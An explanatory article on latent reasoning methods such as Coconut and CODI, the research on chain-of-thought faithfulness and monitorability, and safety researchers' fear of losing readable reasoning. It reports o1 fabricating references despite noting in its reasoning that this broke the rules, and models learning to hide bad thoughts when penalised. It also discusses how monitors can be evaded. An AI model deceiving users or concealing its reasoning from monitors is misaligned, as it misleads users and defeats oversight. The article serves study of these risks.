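# Latent reasoning and the fear of losing readable AI reasoning

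## Reasoning in words, and why safety researchers wanted to keep it

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it down. Since 2024, the strongest models have mostly solved hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, often at great length, before answering. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. People and monitoring software can read it, which many safety researchers came to regard as lucky. In December 2024, researchers at Meta published Coconut, a method by which a model reasons in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Some people feared that if reasoning in vectors worked better, competition would push every laboratory towards it and readable reasoning would be lost.

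How much there is to that fear depends on what happens inside a model between reading a question and writing a word.

### One sum, followed through a model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2-XL, an older model that researchers still use for experiments, has single tokens for short numbers, so the prompt "36+59=" is four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =.

The model looks up each token in a table, which supplies a vector for it, the token's embedding. To this it adds another vector that marks the token's position in the prompt. The result enters the first layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, which is how the vector above the "=" comes to hold anything about 36 and 59. A small network, the MLP, then works on each position by itself.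 Both parts add their output to the vector that the layer received, as in the formula from *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024):

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at a given position after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the "=" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the most likely token should be 95. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it normally produces one token.

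A model can do a sum of this size in one forward pass. In the same paper, researchers further trained GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, to add two numbers, each no larger than 260. They chose that limit because the largest possible sum, 520, is also the largest number the model can write as a single token, so it had to produce the whole answer in one pass. It got 99.74% of the test sums right.

What the layers do with the numbers is less obvious. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, computes this same sum. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the answer's rough size and one that determines its last digit, which combine to give 95. This account is partial because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

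### Why writing the steps down helps

A longer version of the problem might involve adding 36 and 59, multiplying by 3, subtracting 17, and continuing like that for two hundred operations. Each operation needs the result of the one before, so the model cannot do them in parallel. Even on the generous assumption that each operation takes only one layer, GPT-2-XL would use all 48 of its layers with about three-quarters of the operations left to do.

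A chain of thought gets around this. After the model writes 95, the next forward pass treats it as an ordinary input token. It receives an embedding and enters at the first layer, so all 48 layers are available for the multiplication. The model then writes 285, 268, and so on. Each result requires at least one forward pass, but the chain of dependent steps can grow as long as the text does.

An ordinary transformer carries more than the written token from one pass to the next, because attention also reads the hidden states at earlier positions. But this information only moves up through the layers. Layer 31 reads what layer 30 produced, at its own position and at earlier ones, and nothing from higher layers. In a 48-layer model, a partial result that forms at layer 40 above one token can therefore reach only layers 41 to 48 above later tokens. Each move to a later token also uses up at least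 one layer, so unwritten reasoning runs out of layers however many tokens it spans. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written chain of thought.

Within that limit, models do reason without writing out the steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had taken two reasoning steps in one forward pass without writing down the intermediate one. The team says its tools give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it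 tried, so the case shows that hidden multi-step reasoning occurs but provides little evidence of how far it usually goes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the argument about layers exact in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can, without a chain of thought, solve only problems that very shallow logic circuits can solve. With *T* written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of size *T* can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition was the easy case, because a model can do it in parallel. The others were composing permutations (tracking a row of objects through a long series of shuffles), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating logic circuits. On these three, models without a chain of thought either failed or needed many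 layers, while models with one succeeded with only a few.

How much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on the chain's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds very little. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device that updates a fixed amount of memory as it reads. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. These results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. Whether training finds that setting has to be tested in practice.

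### What o1 changed

For some years, people had used prompts such as "let's think step by step" to get models to write out chains of thought. OpenAI trained o1, which appeared in preview in September 2024, to produce better ones. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes doing this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat what earns reward. o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on a question. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, a competition for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

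Much of the new capability now came from the readable text. OpenAI also proposed to monitor this text, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user, on the assumption that it was "faithful and legible". It argued that monitoring would work only if developers did not train the model to make the text comply with policy or please users, since that would reward the model for making its reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI also decided to show users a summary and keep the raw text private, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

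In March 2025 OpenAI reported that reading chains of thought had helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). The procedure is clearer in an earlier, milder case from the o1 system card, the safety report released with that model in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to monitor o1's reasoning and answers for deception. The monitor was right 92% of the time on a small set of known examples. OpenAI then ran it over 102,443 chains of thought that o1-preview had produced in response to synthetic prompts.

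The monitor flagged 180 of them, or 0.17%. In 91 cases the model withheld information to comply with a policy it had imagined. In another 43 it made something up and its chain of thought contained evidence that it knew it was doing so, typically when a user wanted references and the model could not search for them. In one such chain, the model noted that invented references are against the rules and considered admitting that it had none. It supplied references anyway, and OpenAI searched for the first paper but could not find it.

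A reader who saw only that answer would have found a list of plausible titles and could at most have discovered that they were wrong. The chain of thought showed something more serious, that the model had identified the problem before it answered. However, OpenAI found no case in which o1 deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. The monitor was tested on only a small set of examples, so it is unclear how many deceptive chains it missed.

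### Legible, faithful and monitorable

OpenAI's proviso mentions two properties, legibility and faithfulness. Text is legible when a person can read and understand it, and faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitoring requires a somewhat different property, monitorability, which a model has when a person or software can detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought.

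The sum from earlier shows how legible text can fail to be faithful. When asked how it got 95 from 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. But Anthropic's researchers had seen the model combine a rough estimate with a last digit it worked out separately. They think the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. Chains of thought can be unfaithful in the same way. The written steps matched the internal ones when the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, but when they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that their tools found no trace of.

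Text can also be complete without being legible. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score legibility separately from coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A proof in a language the user cannot read scores zero for legibility but may still score full marks for coverage. The team, at Google DeepMind, chose these measures partly because nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, which would require comparing the text with a full reading of the internal computation. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage on hard problems they had solved. Another language model did the grading. The tests did not involve models that were trying to hide anything, so the scores reflect how models write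 by default.

Legible reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will learn anything useful from it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models look for security flaws in computer code. In one case, the model argued that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a string, would make a program underestimate the memory it needed and so overflow it. The argument reads well but is wrong, because the functions that measure the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviews rejected it. Over 59 test cases for one model, the jury's exact verdicts were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would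 have been right 53% of the time. The jury had to spot technical errors, which is probably harder than spotting a sentence in which a model admits to making up references.

That difference is why monitoring can work with text that is not fully faithful. The o1 chain about references was useful because the incriminating thought appeared somewhere in it, whether or not it recorded how the model composed its fake titles. For the same reason, the argument about layers matters more to safety researchers than any single test of faithfulness. If a scheme takes more dependent steps than the model has layers for, the model has to do some of the work in written tokens. The architecture does not require those tokens to be readable English. Models pick up that habit from human text, and Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use words with meanings of its own, or keep the damning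 part of its reasoning in the layers and write down only the harmless part.

### Where "neuralese" comes from

"Neuralese", the informal word for reasoning in vectors, is older than the worry about losing readable reasoning. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) suggested the name in *Translating Neuralese* for the improvised language of trained programs, or agents, that learn to cooperate in pairs by sending each other vectors. In one of their games, two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, and neither can see the other. They succeed by exchanging messages, but an observer cannot tell from the numbers whether the messages give the cars' coordinates at every moment or only mark when they enter and leave the intersection.

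Andreas and colleagues wanted to translate the vectors into English. There were no bilingual speakers to learn from, so for each vector they worked out what a listener who received it should believe about the sender's situation. They did the same for the short English phrases that people used when playing the game, and chose the phrase that induced the most similar belief as the translation. Their slides show a block of six numbers translated as "all clear". They also proved that a sensible listener using such a translation would lose only a limited amount of reward in an idealised version of the game.

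By September 2026 the word was being used for the reasoning of a single model, rather than for messages between agents. Hashim uses it for reasoning that an AI system does "in its head", in a form that people cannot reliably understand or monitor. The word now carries the assumption that nobody can translate this reasoning, although it once named a language that researchers set out to translate. The 2017 method does not show whether people can translate a single model's reasoning, because it depended on a listener whose beliefs the researchers could model and on people who played the same game in English.

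## How Coconut lets a model reason in vectors

In an ordinary transformer, a result that forms in a late layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", also lets it return as a vector. Meta researchers introduced the method in a paper first posted on 9 December 2024. The numbers below come from a later revision, which cites work from September 2025. Most are for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers.

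### The hidden state as the next input

To turn the final hidden state at position $t$, $h_t$, into probabilities for the next token, a model normally multiplies it by a matrix $W$, which gives each token a score, and applies the softmax function to the scores:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token $x_{t+1}$ and looks up its embedding, $e(x_{t+1})$, which becomes the input at the next position.

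In latent mode, Coconut leaves out the choice and the look-up, and $h_t$ itself becomes the next input. It fits because hidden states and embeddings have the same length, 768 numbers in this GPT-2. The team calls a hidden state that re-enters the model in this way a continuous thought. If the question takes up positions 1 to $n$, the inputs for a run of six thoughts are:

$$e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_n),\; h_n, h_{n+1}, \ldots, h_{n+5}$$

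A special marker at the end of the question switches the model into latent mode. After a fixed number of latent thoughts, another marker switches it back, and it writes the rest in tokens. While writing, the model can attend to all of the latent thoughts, just as it can to any other earlier positions.

Each thought takes a full forward pass, as a token does. In a 12-layer model, six thoughts extend the longest possible chain of dependent steps from 12 layers to 84, and none of that work appears as text.

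### Training the model to do without written steps

A language model normally learns by predicting the next token of an existing text. No text contains correct continuous thoughts, so the model has to learn to produce them without examples. The Meta team trained the model in stages, using a curriculum adapted from an earlier method called iCoT (implicit chain of thought). Training starts with problems that have written solutions, then gradually removes the steps of each solution, beginning with the first.

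One of the problems comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs $100, and the question is how much he pays in a year. The written solution consists of four bare equations, and training goes through it like this:

| Stage | Continuous thoughts after the question | Text the model learns to write |
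|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300, answer 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300, answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12/4=3, 100×3=300, answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100×3=300, answer 300 |
| Final | 6 | answer 300 |

In general, stage $k$ replaces the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts. The team set $c$ to 2 for GSM8K and to 1 for two logic tasks, where the curriculum runs to six stages. The final stage in the table is for solutions with more than three steps.

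The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covers only the text in the right-hand column. If that text consists of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the loss at stage $k$ is:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_j \mid \text{question},\; k \times c \text{ thoughts},\; y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Under this formula, the two vectors at stage 1 only have to help the model write "2/0.5=4" and whatever follows, so they don't have to encode "4−2=2". If the model can work out the missing 2 from the question while it writes the next equation, the loss will be just as low even if the vectors are useless. A model can therefore finish the curriculum with high accuracy without doing any of its reasoning in the vectors.

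Training also becomes sequential. With ordinary text, all the inputs exist in advance, so the model can process every position in a single pass. But the model has to compute each continuous thought before it can start on the next. The first pass reads the question and produces the first thought, and each later pass produces one more. After all $n$ thoughts are computed, a final pass takes them in and computes the loss on the remaining text. That makes $n+1$ passes, or seven for the last two stages of the grass problem. The model can store and reuse its results for earlier positions, but the passes still have to run one after another.

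Because the thoughts are vectors of continuous numbers rather than discrete choices, training can use later mistakes to improve them. If the model makes an error when predicting "12/4=3", training can pass the correction back through every earlier thought to the layers that computed it.

### What the method achieved

The team compared Coconut with the same GPT-2 model trained either to write out the solution before the answer or to give the answer directly. Besides GSM8K, the team used two logic tasks about invented creatures. In ProntoQA, the model gets a list of rules such as "Every lorpus is floral" and must decide whether a statement, such as that Stella is "not floral", is true or false. The team built the other task, ProsQA, to require more planning. A typical question is "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?", and the rules form a network with an average of 23 nodes and 36 connections. The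 shortest route to the answer is 3.8 steps on average, and many branches lead elsewhere.

Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |

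Coconut's token counts include its six continuous thoughts, so they are exactly six higher than those for answer-only training. A thought takes about as long as a token, so Coconut saves time only by using fewer thoughts than a written chain uses tokens. On GSM8K, Coconut took an average of 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 seconds with a written chain.

On maths, Coconut was twice as accurate as answering directly but almost nine points less accurate than written reasoning. On ProsQA, it was far more accurate than both. The benefit shrank when the team tried larger models on GSM8K. Llama 3.2-3B rose from 26.0% with answer-only training to 31.7% with Coconut, and Llama 3-8B rose from 42.2% to 43.6%. The team suggests that larger models may find it harder to switch to vectors because they have had so much training on language.

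Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replicated the GPT-2 results in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, getting 34.2% on GSM8K, 99.9% on ProntoQA and 96.3% on ProsQA. Their figures for written reasoning were also within about a point of the originals. Researchers disagree about what produces these results.

### How much is due to the vectors

Unlike ordinary training on written solutions, Coconut hides the written steps in stages and supplies vectors in their place. The team tested each of these two changes without the other. They also compared Coconut with iCoT, which deletes the written solution token by token without replacing it.

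| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Thoughts without the curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens in place of the steps | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| iCoT | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The vectors didn't help without the curriculum. A model trained with continuous thoughts from the start, using only questions and answers, did slightly worse on GSM8K than one trained to answer directly. On ProntoQA it did barely better than chance. Coconut therefore depends on written reasoning during training, even though the finished model doesn't write any.

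On ProsQA, the training curriculum produces nearly all of Coconut's gain without the vectors. Coconut scores 19.5 points higher than written reasoning, and the lead is still 18 points when nothing replaces the deleted steps. Replacing them with pause tokens, which are identical every time and carry no results from one step to the next, gives a score within half a point of Coconut's, and iCoT scores higher than Coconut.

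The team has a plausible explanation for why hiding steps helps. A model that trains on complete solutions is always predicting the next step, which makes it shortsighted. If the first two steps are missing, it has to look further ahead to write the third. In another experiment, the researchers made a model trained with Coconut write out the entire chain, with no continuous thoughts. It still gave more correct answers than the model trained on written chains, and it invented fewer connections. A developer could get that part of the benefit and keep the reasoning readable.

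GSM8K provides better evidence that the vectors help, because continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by ten points with the same curriculum. We would expect this from the argument about layers, since only continuous thoughts carry results from late layers back to the first. The gap is less impressive given that iCoT reaches 30.0% without any continuous thoughts. The team thinks iCoT is easier to train because its schedule is finer, removing one token at a time. They left combining that schedule with continuous thoughts to future work.

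On GSM8K, accuracy also rose as the team went from no thoughts per deleted step to one and then two, but with three it fell slightly and training became unstable. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the total from 6 thoughts to 21. Accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%, while Coconut's speed advantage fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. A written chain can get longer when a problem is harder, but Coconut has not yet been shown to make use of a longer chain of vectors.

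### The claim of a breadth-first search

The Meta team had a more ambitious explanation for the result on ProsQA. A written chain has to name one concept at each step, so an early wrong choice can lead to a dead end, while a vector might keep several options open. The team compared this to breadth-first search, which examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, instead of following one path to its end. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) proves for a simplified model that each new thought can extend a mixture of options by one step.

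The paper's main example is a question in which Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus, and the model has to work out that he is also a bompus. The model trained on written reasoning chains got stuck and invented a rule, "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut wrote a path to the wrong concept when it used one continuous thought, but solved the problem when it used two.

To see what changed between the first and second thoughts, the researchers interrupted the model after each one and had it write the next step in words. Such a step has the form "Every … is a …", so they measured the probability of each concept filling the first gap. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability at 0.33, followed by "grimpus" at 0.32, "zhorpus" at 0.16 and "sterpus", which leads nowhere, at 0.01. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had 0.87. It lies on a different branch from "lempus", so the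 model would not have reached it by committing to the most probable concept after the first thought.

Over the whole test set, the model typically spread probability across several concepts after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second. The team acknowledges that this differs from a textbook breadth-first search, which would treat all options equally. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) agree that one vector can encode several candidates. But they found that the model drops some paths before exploring them far enough, so they do not think the process amounts to a structured search.

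A more basic problem with inferring a search from these probabilities is that any language model unsure of the next word spreads probability over several words, and it need not have explored what follows from each. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that models without latent training did not produce the same pattern, so Coconut's training seems to matter. But the paper argues that such a pattern cannot establish the mechanism behind it. The vectors hold several paths at once only if they contain competing wrong candidates alongside the right one.

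The strongest evidence against the search comes from removing the thoughts. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, then removed all the thoughts and checked which of the two possible answers the model gave a higher probability. Accuracy was 99.0% with or without the thoughts. In three other models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

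They also converted the hidden state at each reasoning step into probabilities for the concepts in the question. In a model trained on written chains, the correct next concept dominated the early steps and the final answer dominated at the end. In the Coconut model, the final answer dominated from the beginning. The researchers conclude that the model finds the answer in a single forward pass and then copies it through the thoughts. This is plausible because a route of about four steps can fit into 12 layers. The Meta team also said that computing capacity might not be what limits models on its two logic tasks.

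The original measurement could easily have missed this. The researchers had the model complete "Every … is a …", but the correct answer in ProsQA is always at the end of a branch, so no rule begins with it. The answer was therefore never a sensible word for the first gap, even if the model had already found it.

Models can learn to rely on their vector thoughts under other conditions, however. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, without earlier language training, on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its thoughts favoured the correct next concept but also gave real weight to wrong neighbouring concepts, as the search explanation predicts. A 12-layer model with the same vector length as GPT-2 also needed its thoughts, so size alone does not explain the shortcut. The researchers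 suspect that earlier language training causes it, because that training rewards a model for settling on one token in its last layers. If they are right, the models developers would want to convert are the least likely to learn a parallel search this way.

### CODI, a successor

Coconut's nine-point deficit on GSM8K led other researchers to look for a better way to train the vectors. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) blamed the curriculum, in which a mistake at one stage can carry over into the next. Their method has no stages and trains the same model in two roles on each problem. As the teacher, it learns to write the solution and the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer.

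Both versions lead up to the phrase "The answer is:". By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden states there reflect the steps it has written. CODI trains the student to have similar hidden states at the same colon, using the average difference across all $M$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\left|\,\mathrm{sg}\!\left[h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}}\right] - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

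The "sg" stands for stop gradient, which means this term adjusts only the student, moving it towards the teacher. The full loss is a weighted sum of this term and the ordinary prediction errors of teacher and student. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's solution. In the grass problem, that step would be "100×3=300", and the teacher could copy the 300 without its hidden state reflecting any of the earlier reasoning.

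With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning and the 34.1% that the Meta team had reported for Coconut. It was also 2.7 times as fast as writing the steps. With the larger Llama 3.2-1B, CODI scored 55.6% against 61.6% for written reasoning, still far above the 30.9% from answer-only training. The written chains in both comparisons contained only equations. When Shen and colleagues used solutions with explanations in prose, CODI matched written reasoning on GPT-2 and was again a few points behind on Llama.

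CODI removes Coconut's curriculum, but the student still has to compute its thoughts one after another during training, and the teacher still needs written solutions to learn from.

### Removing and corrupting the thoughts

Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent thoughts that trained Coconut and CODI models could use. On ProsQA, this made almost no difference, even when they allowed none. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise found nearly perfect ProsQA scores however many latent steps its GPT-2 and Qwen-3 models took. ProsQA, where Coconut won so clearly, is therefore poor evidence for latent reasoning of any kind.

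On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with the number of thoughts. Cui and colleagues still see signs of a shortcut, because CODI on Llama kept about 30% accuracy with no thoughts. But Shen and colleagues got almost exactly the same accuracy from Llama 3.2-1B with answer-only training. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests that the model solves the easier problems in a single pass and that the thoughts account for the remaining 25 or so percentage points.

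In another test, Cui and colleagues added random noise, about a hundred times as large as the vectors themselves, to the latent input just before the answer. The accuracy of Coconut on Llama fell from about 34% to about 20% on GSM8K. When they did the same to the last token of a written chain, accuracy fell close to zero. They take this to mean that written reasoning depends on its steps, while latent reasoning partly bypasses them. However, noise that large is unlike anything in the models' training, so accuracy with the written chain may have collapsed partly because the model handles nonsensical input badly.

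*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a gentler method, setting one of the six thoughts to zero and counting how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, and some thoughts mattered more than others. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the rate was mostly below 10%. Answers generally changed more often with Coconut than with CODI, and less often in stronger models. The paper also traced how changing one thought affected later ones. Early thoughts often acted directly on the last one, whereas written steps mostly influenced the next step. So the vectors contribute on maths, but they do not behave like a sequence of written steps in another notation.

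Zhang and colleagues reach the most negative verdict, calling the thoughts placeholders. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, then tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Before each model answered, they swapped its thoughts for those from a different question. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with its own thoughts and 61.0% with the swapped ones. When they swapped written chains instead, its score dropped from 62.8% to 43.4%. The thoughts hardly mattered in this setting, but the models had learned to use them only on ProntoQA, which models can solve without them, so it would have been surprising if they depended on them for questions about law or medicine.

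Zhang and colleagues also found that Coconut picks up misleading patterns. They trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions where about 75% of the correct answers were option C. Afterwards, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on balanced data. They did not train a model with written reasoning on the same biased questions, so the experiment cannot show that vectors make the problem worse.

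How much a model relies on its thoughts seems to depend on how tightly training constrains them. Cui and colleagues tested CoLaR, which, unlike Coconut, trains each vector to match an average of the model's representations of several written tokens. Without its thoughts, CoLaR's accuracy fell to almost zero on GSM8K and to about the level of guessing on ProsQA. But its vectors held fewer alternative paths at once than Coconut's. Looser training lets the vectors hold more possibilities, but it also makes it easier for the model to ignore them.

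## The first alarm among safety researchers

Meta's paper worried some safety researchers within days, long before anyone had tested how much Coconut's vectors contributed to its results. In mid-December 2024, Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *AI #94*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that the method would presumably make language models' thinking much harder to understand. He quoted the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who expected something like it to turn the models from "wordsmiths" (internet slang for people who think in words) into "shape-rotators" (people who think in spatial images). Critch added that the models' thoughts would become harder to debug or audit.

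Mowshowitz thought that if latent reasoning turned out to be the right approach, it would probably break many of the methods people were counting on to find out what models are doing. He didn't know whether it would be useful at all, and he was sceptical of the claim about breadth-first search.

### Biddulph's argument

A fuller version of the worry appeared on 20 January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Biddulph (2025), in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, went through the Meta paper and considered what would follow if the approach caught on. His argument comes down to five claims:

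1. A model's written reasoning is the best view people have of how it reaches its answers.
2. Vectors can do the work that written reasoning does.
3. Vectors may do that work better.
4. If they do, competing laboratories will adopt them.
5. People will then lose their view of the reasoning.

The evidence that written reasoning is valuable came from o1, not Coconut. OpenAI had caught o1 inventing references by reading its chains of thought. Biddulph called such text hugely valuable for monitoring, provided researchers could make sure it was faithful.

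Coconut provided some evidence that a model can reason in vectors instead of words. It did better on maths than a model that answered directly. But Biddulph acknowledged that it did worse on maths than written reasoning and better only on two toy logic tasks, one of which the Meta team had built for the paper.

In a footnote he pointed out a further weakness. Pause tokens did about as well as continuous thoughts on that task, ProsQA, so he concluded that the vectors might not be what let the model consider several paths at once. He thought the Meta team should also have measured those paths in the version with pause tokens. Even so, he expected that the vectors would probably show some benefit in a test with larger networks of rules and fewer thoughts. Later tests that removed the thoughts justified his doubts about the original task.

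The idea that models might reason better in vectors than in text was mostly conjecture. Biddulph started by arguing that ordinary text is wasteful. A model uses a full forward pass on each word, even words like "the" and "is" that do little to advance the argument, and it discards most of the information in its hidden state each time it picks a token.

He also explained the poor result on maths: grade-school problems rarely require trying several approaches, whereas advanced mathematics and scientific research do. He therefore thought the logic tasks might be a better guide to future models. This was a reasonable guess in January 2025, but it relies on the benchmark where the vectors turned out to matter least.

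His other reason was that some thinking is hard to put into words. A mathematician may turn a shape around in their mind for minutes while looking for a proof, and would find the proof much harder using only words. But a language model can already work without words for as many steps as it has layers. The comparison supports a change of design only if useful wordless thoughts often need more steps than that, and Coconut's results on grade-school maths are weak evidence of how often they do.

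Biddulph suggested that English might hold models back the way hand-coded human knowledge held back earlier AI programs, but he said it was unclear to him what would happen.

### Why laboratories might switch

Whether better performance would lead laboratories to adopt reasoning in vectors was also conjecture, and Biddulph thought it depended on the size of the improvement. If vectors were only somewhat more efficient, he thought a laboratory might still do better commercially with English, because developers find it easier to train, evaluate and debug a model whose reasoning they can read. If vectors were much more efficient, it might be hard to persuade any laboratory to hold back while its competitors went ahead. Coconut's results gave laboratories little reason to switch, because on maths it was faster but less accurate than reasoning in English.

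Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was more pessimistic. In March 2025, OpenAI published experiments in which a model penalised for bad thoughts in its chain of thought learned to hide them, and recommended that developers not train models this way. Kokotajlo welcomed the recommendation but wondered how long developers would follow it given their commercial incentives. He expected researchers to discover, probably within a few years, that with far more reinforcement learning, written chains of thought turn into an alien language because it is more efficient, and that training models to think in neuralese improves performance.

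Company executives would then have to choose between giving up readable reasoning and falling behind. Kokotajlo thought they could avoid this choice if the main developers agreed with one another and with the government to keep reasoning readable. He didn't expect them to manage it, because it would take a lot of work, rivals would have to be on good terms again, and it might also require regulation. He predicted that most or all of the developers would give up readable reasoning.

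Kokotajlo's prediction depends much less on Coconut than Biddulph's argument does. If reinforcement learning alone can make written reasoning unreadable, people could lose the ability to follow it even if nobody ever gets reasoning in vectors to work well. But Kokotajlo was forecasting research as well as company behavior, since he described discoveries that he expected other people to make.

Some readers thought commercial incentives could also favor readable reasoning. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post online by mid-March 2025, urged developers not to use vector reasoning in their most advanced models. One commenter replied that if people could get laboratories to do that, they wouldn't be in the current situation. The author mostly agreed but thought it was still worth saying what laboratories should do. Another commenter was more hopeful, because readable reasoning has everyday uses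 that give even researchers uninterested in safety a reason to keep it. Biddulph had made a similar point about debugging. Neither had figures for how much that convenience is worth to a company, so it is hard to say how large a performance gain would outweigh it.

### What would be lost

Safety researchers already knew that written reasoning could be unfaithful, and many were trying to make it more faithful. Biddulph worried that reasoning in vectors would make this work obsolete, because there would be no text to improve.

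Researchers can still study reasoning text when it is unfaithful. They can change a step and see whether the answer changes, compare the text with what they find inside the model, or train the model differently and check whether the text gets more accurate. Even flawed text can reveal misbehavior, as it did when o1 invented references. If o1 had done that part of its reasoning in vectors, OpenAI's monitor would have had only the references themselves to examine.

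Biddulph pointed out that if a model reasoned in vectors, developers could easily train it to give plausible explanations of its reasoning, but it would be hard to tell whether the model had made them up after the fact. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a harmless example of this problem.

*Reflections on Neuralese* gives a more technical reason to expect that latent reasoning will be hard to read. A continuous thought is more useful than a token only if it holds information that the model would lose by picking a token. Converting the vector into its most likely token therefore discards that information. The argument rules out only this simplest kind of translation, and a description of several sentences might do better. But the post suggests that many vectors may have no translation that is both compact and faithful. It compares the problem to reading an arbitrary hidden state from the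 middle of a model, which researchers had not solved either.

The post also discusses translating neuralese by working out what situation led to a message, an approach from earlier research on pairs of cooperating agents. Suppose a user asks for secure code, and one model plans to write it honestly while another plans to deceive the user. Both plans arose from the same request, so a translator that recovers the request will translate them identically. The method may be good enough for agents that have nothing to hide, but it would miss the deception a safety monitor is looking for.

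### The way back to words

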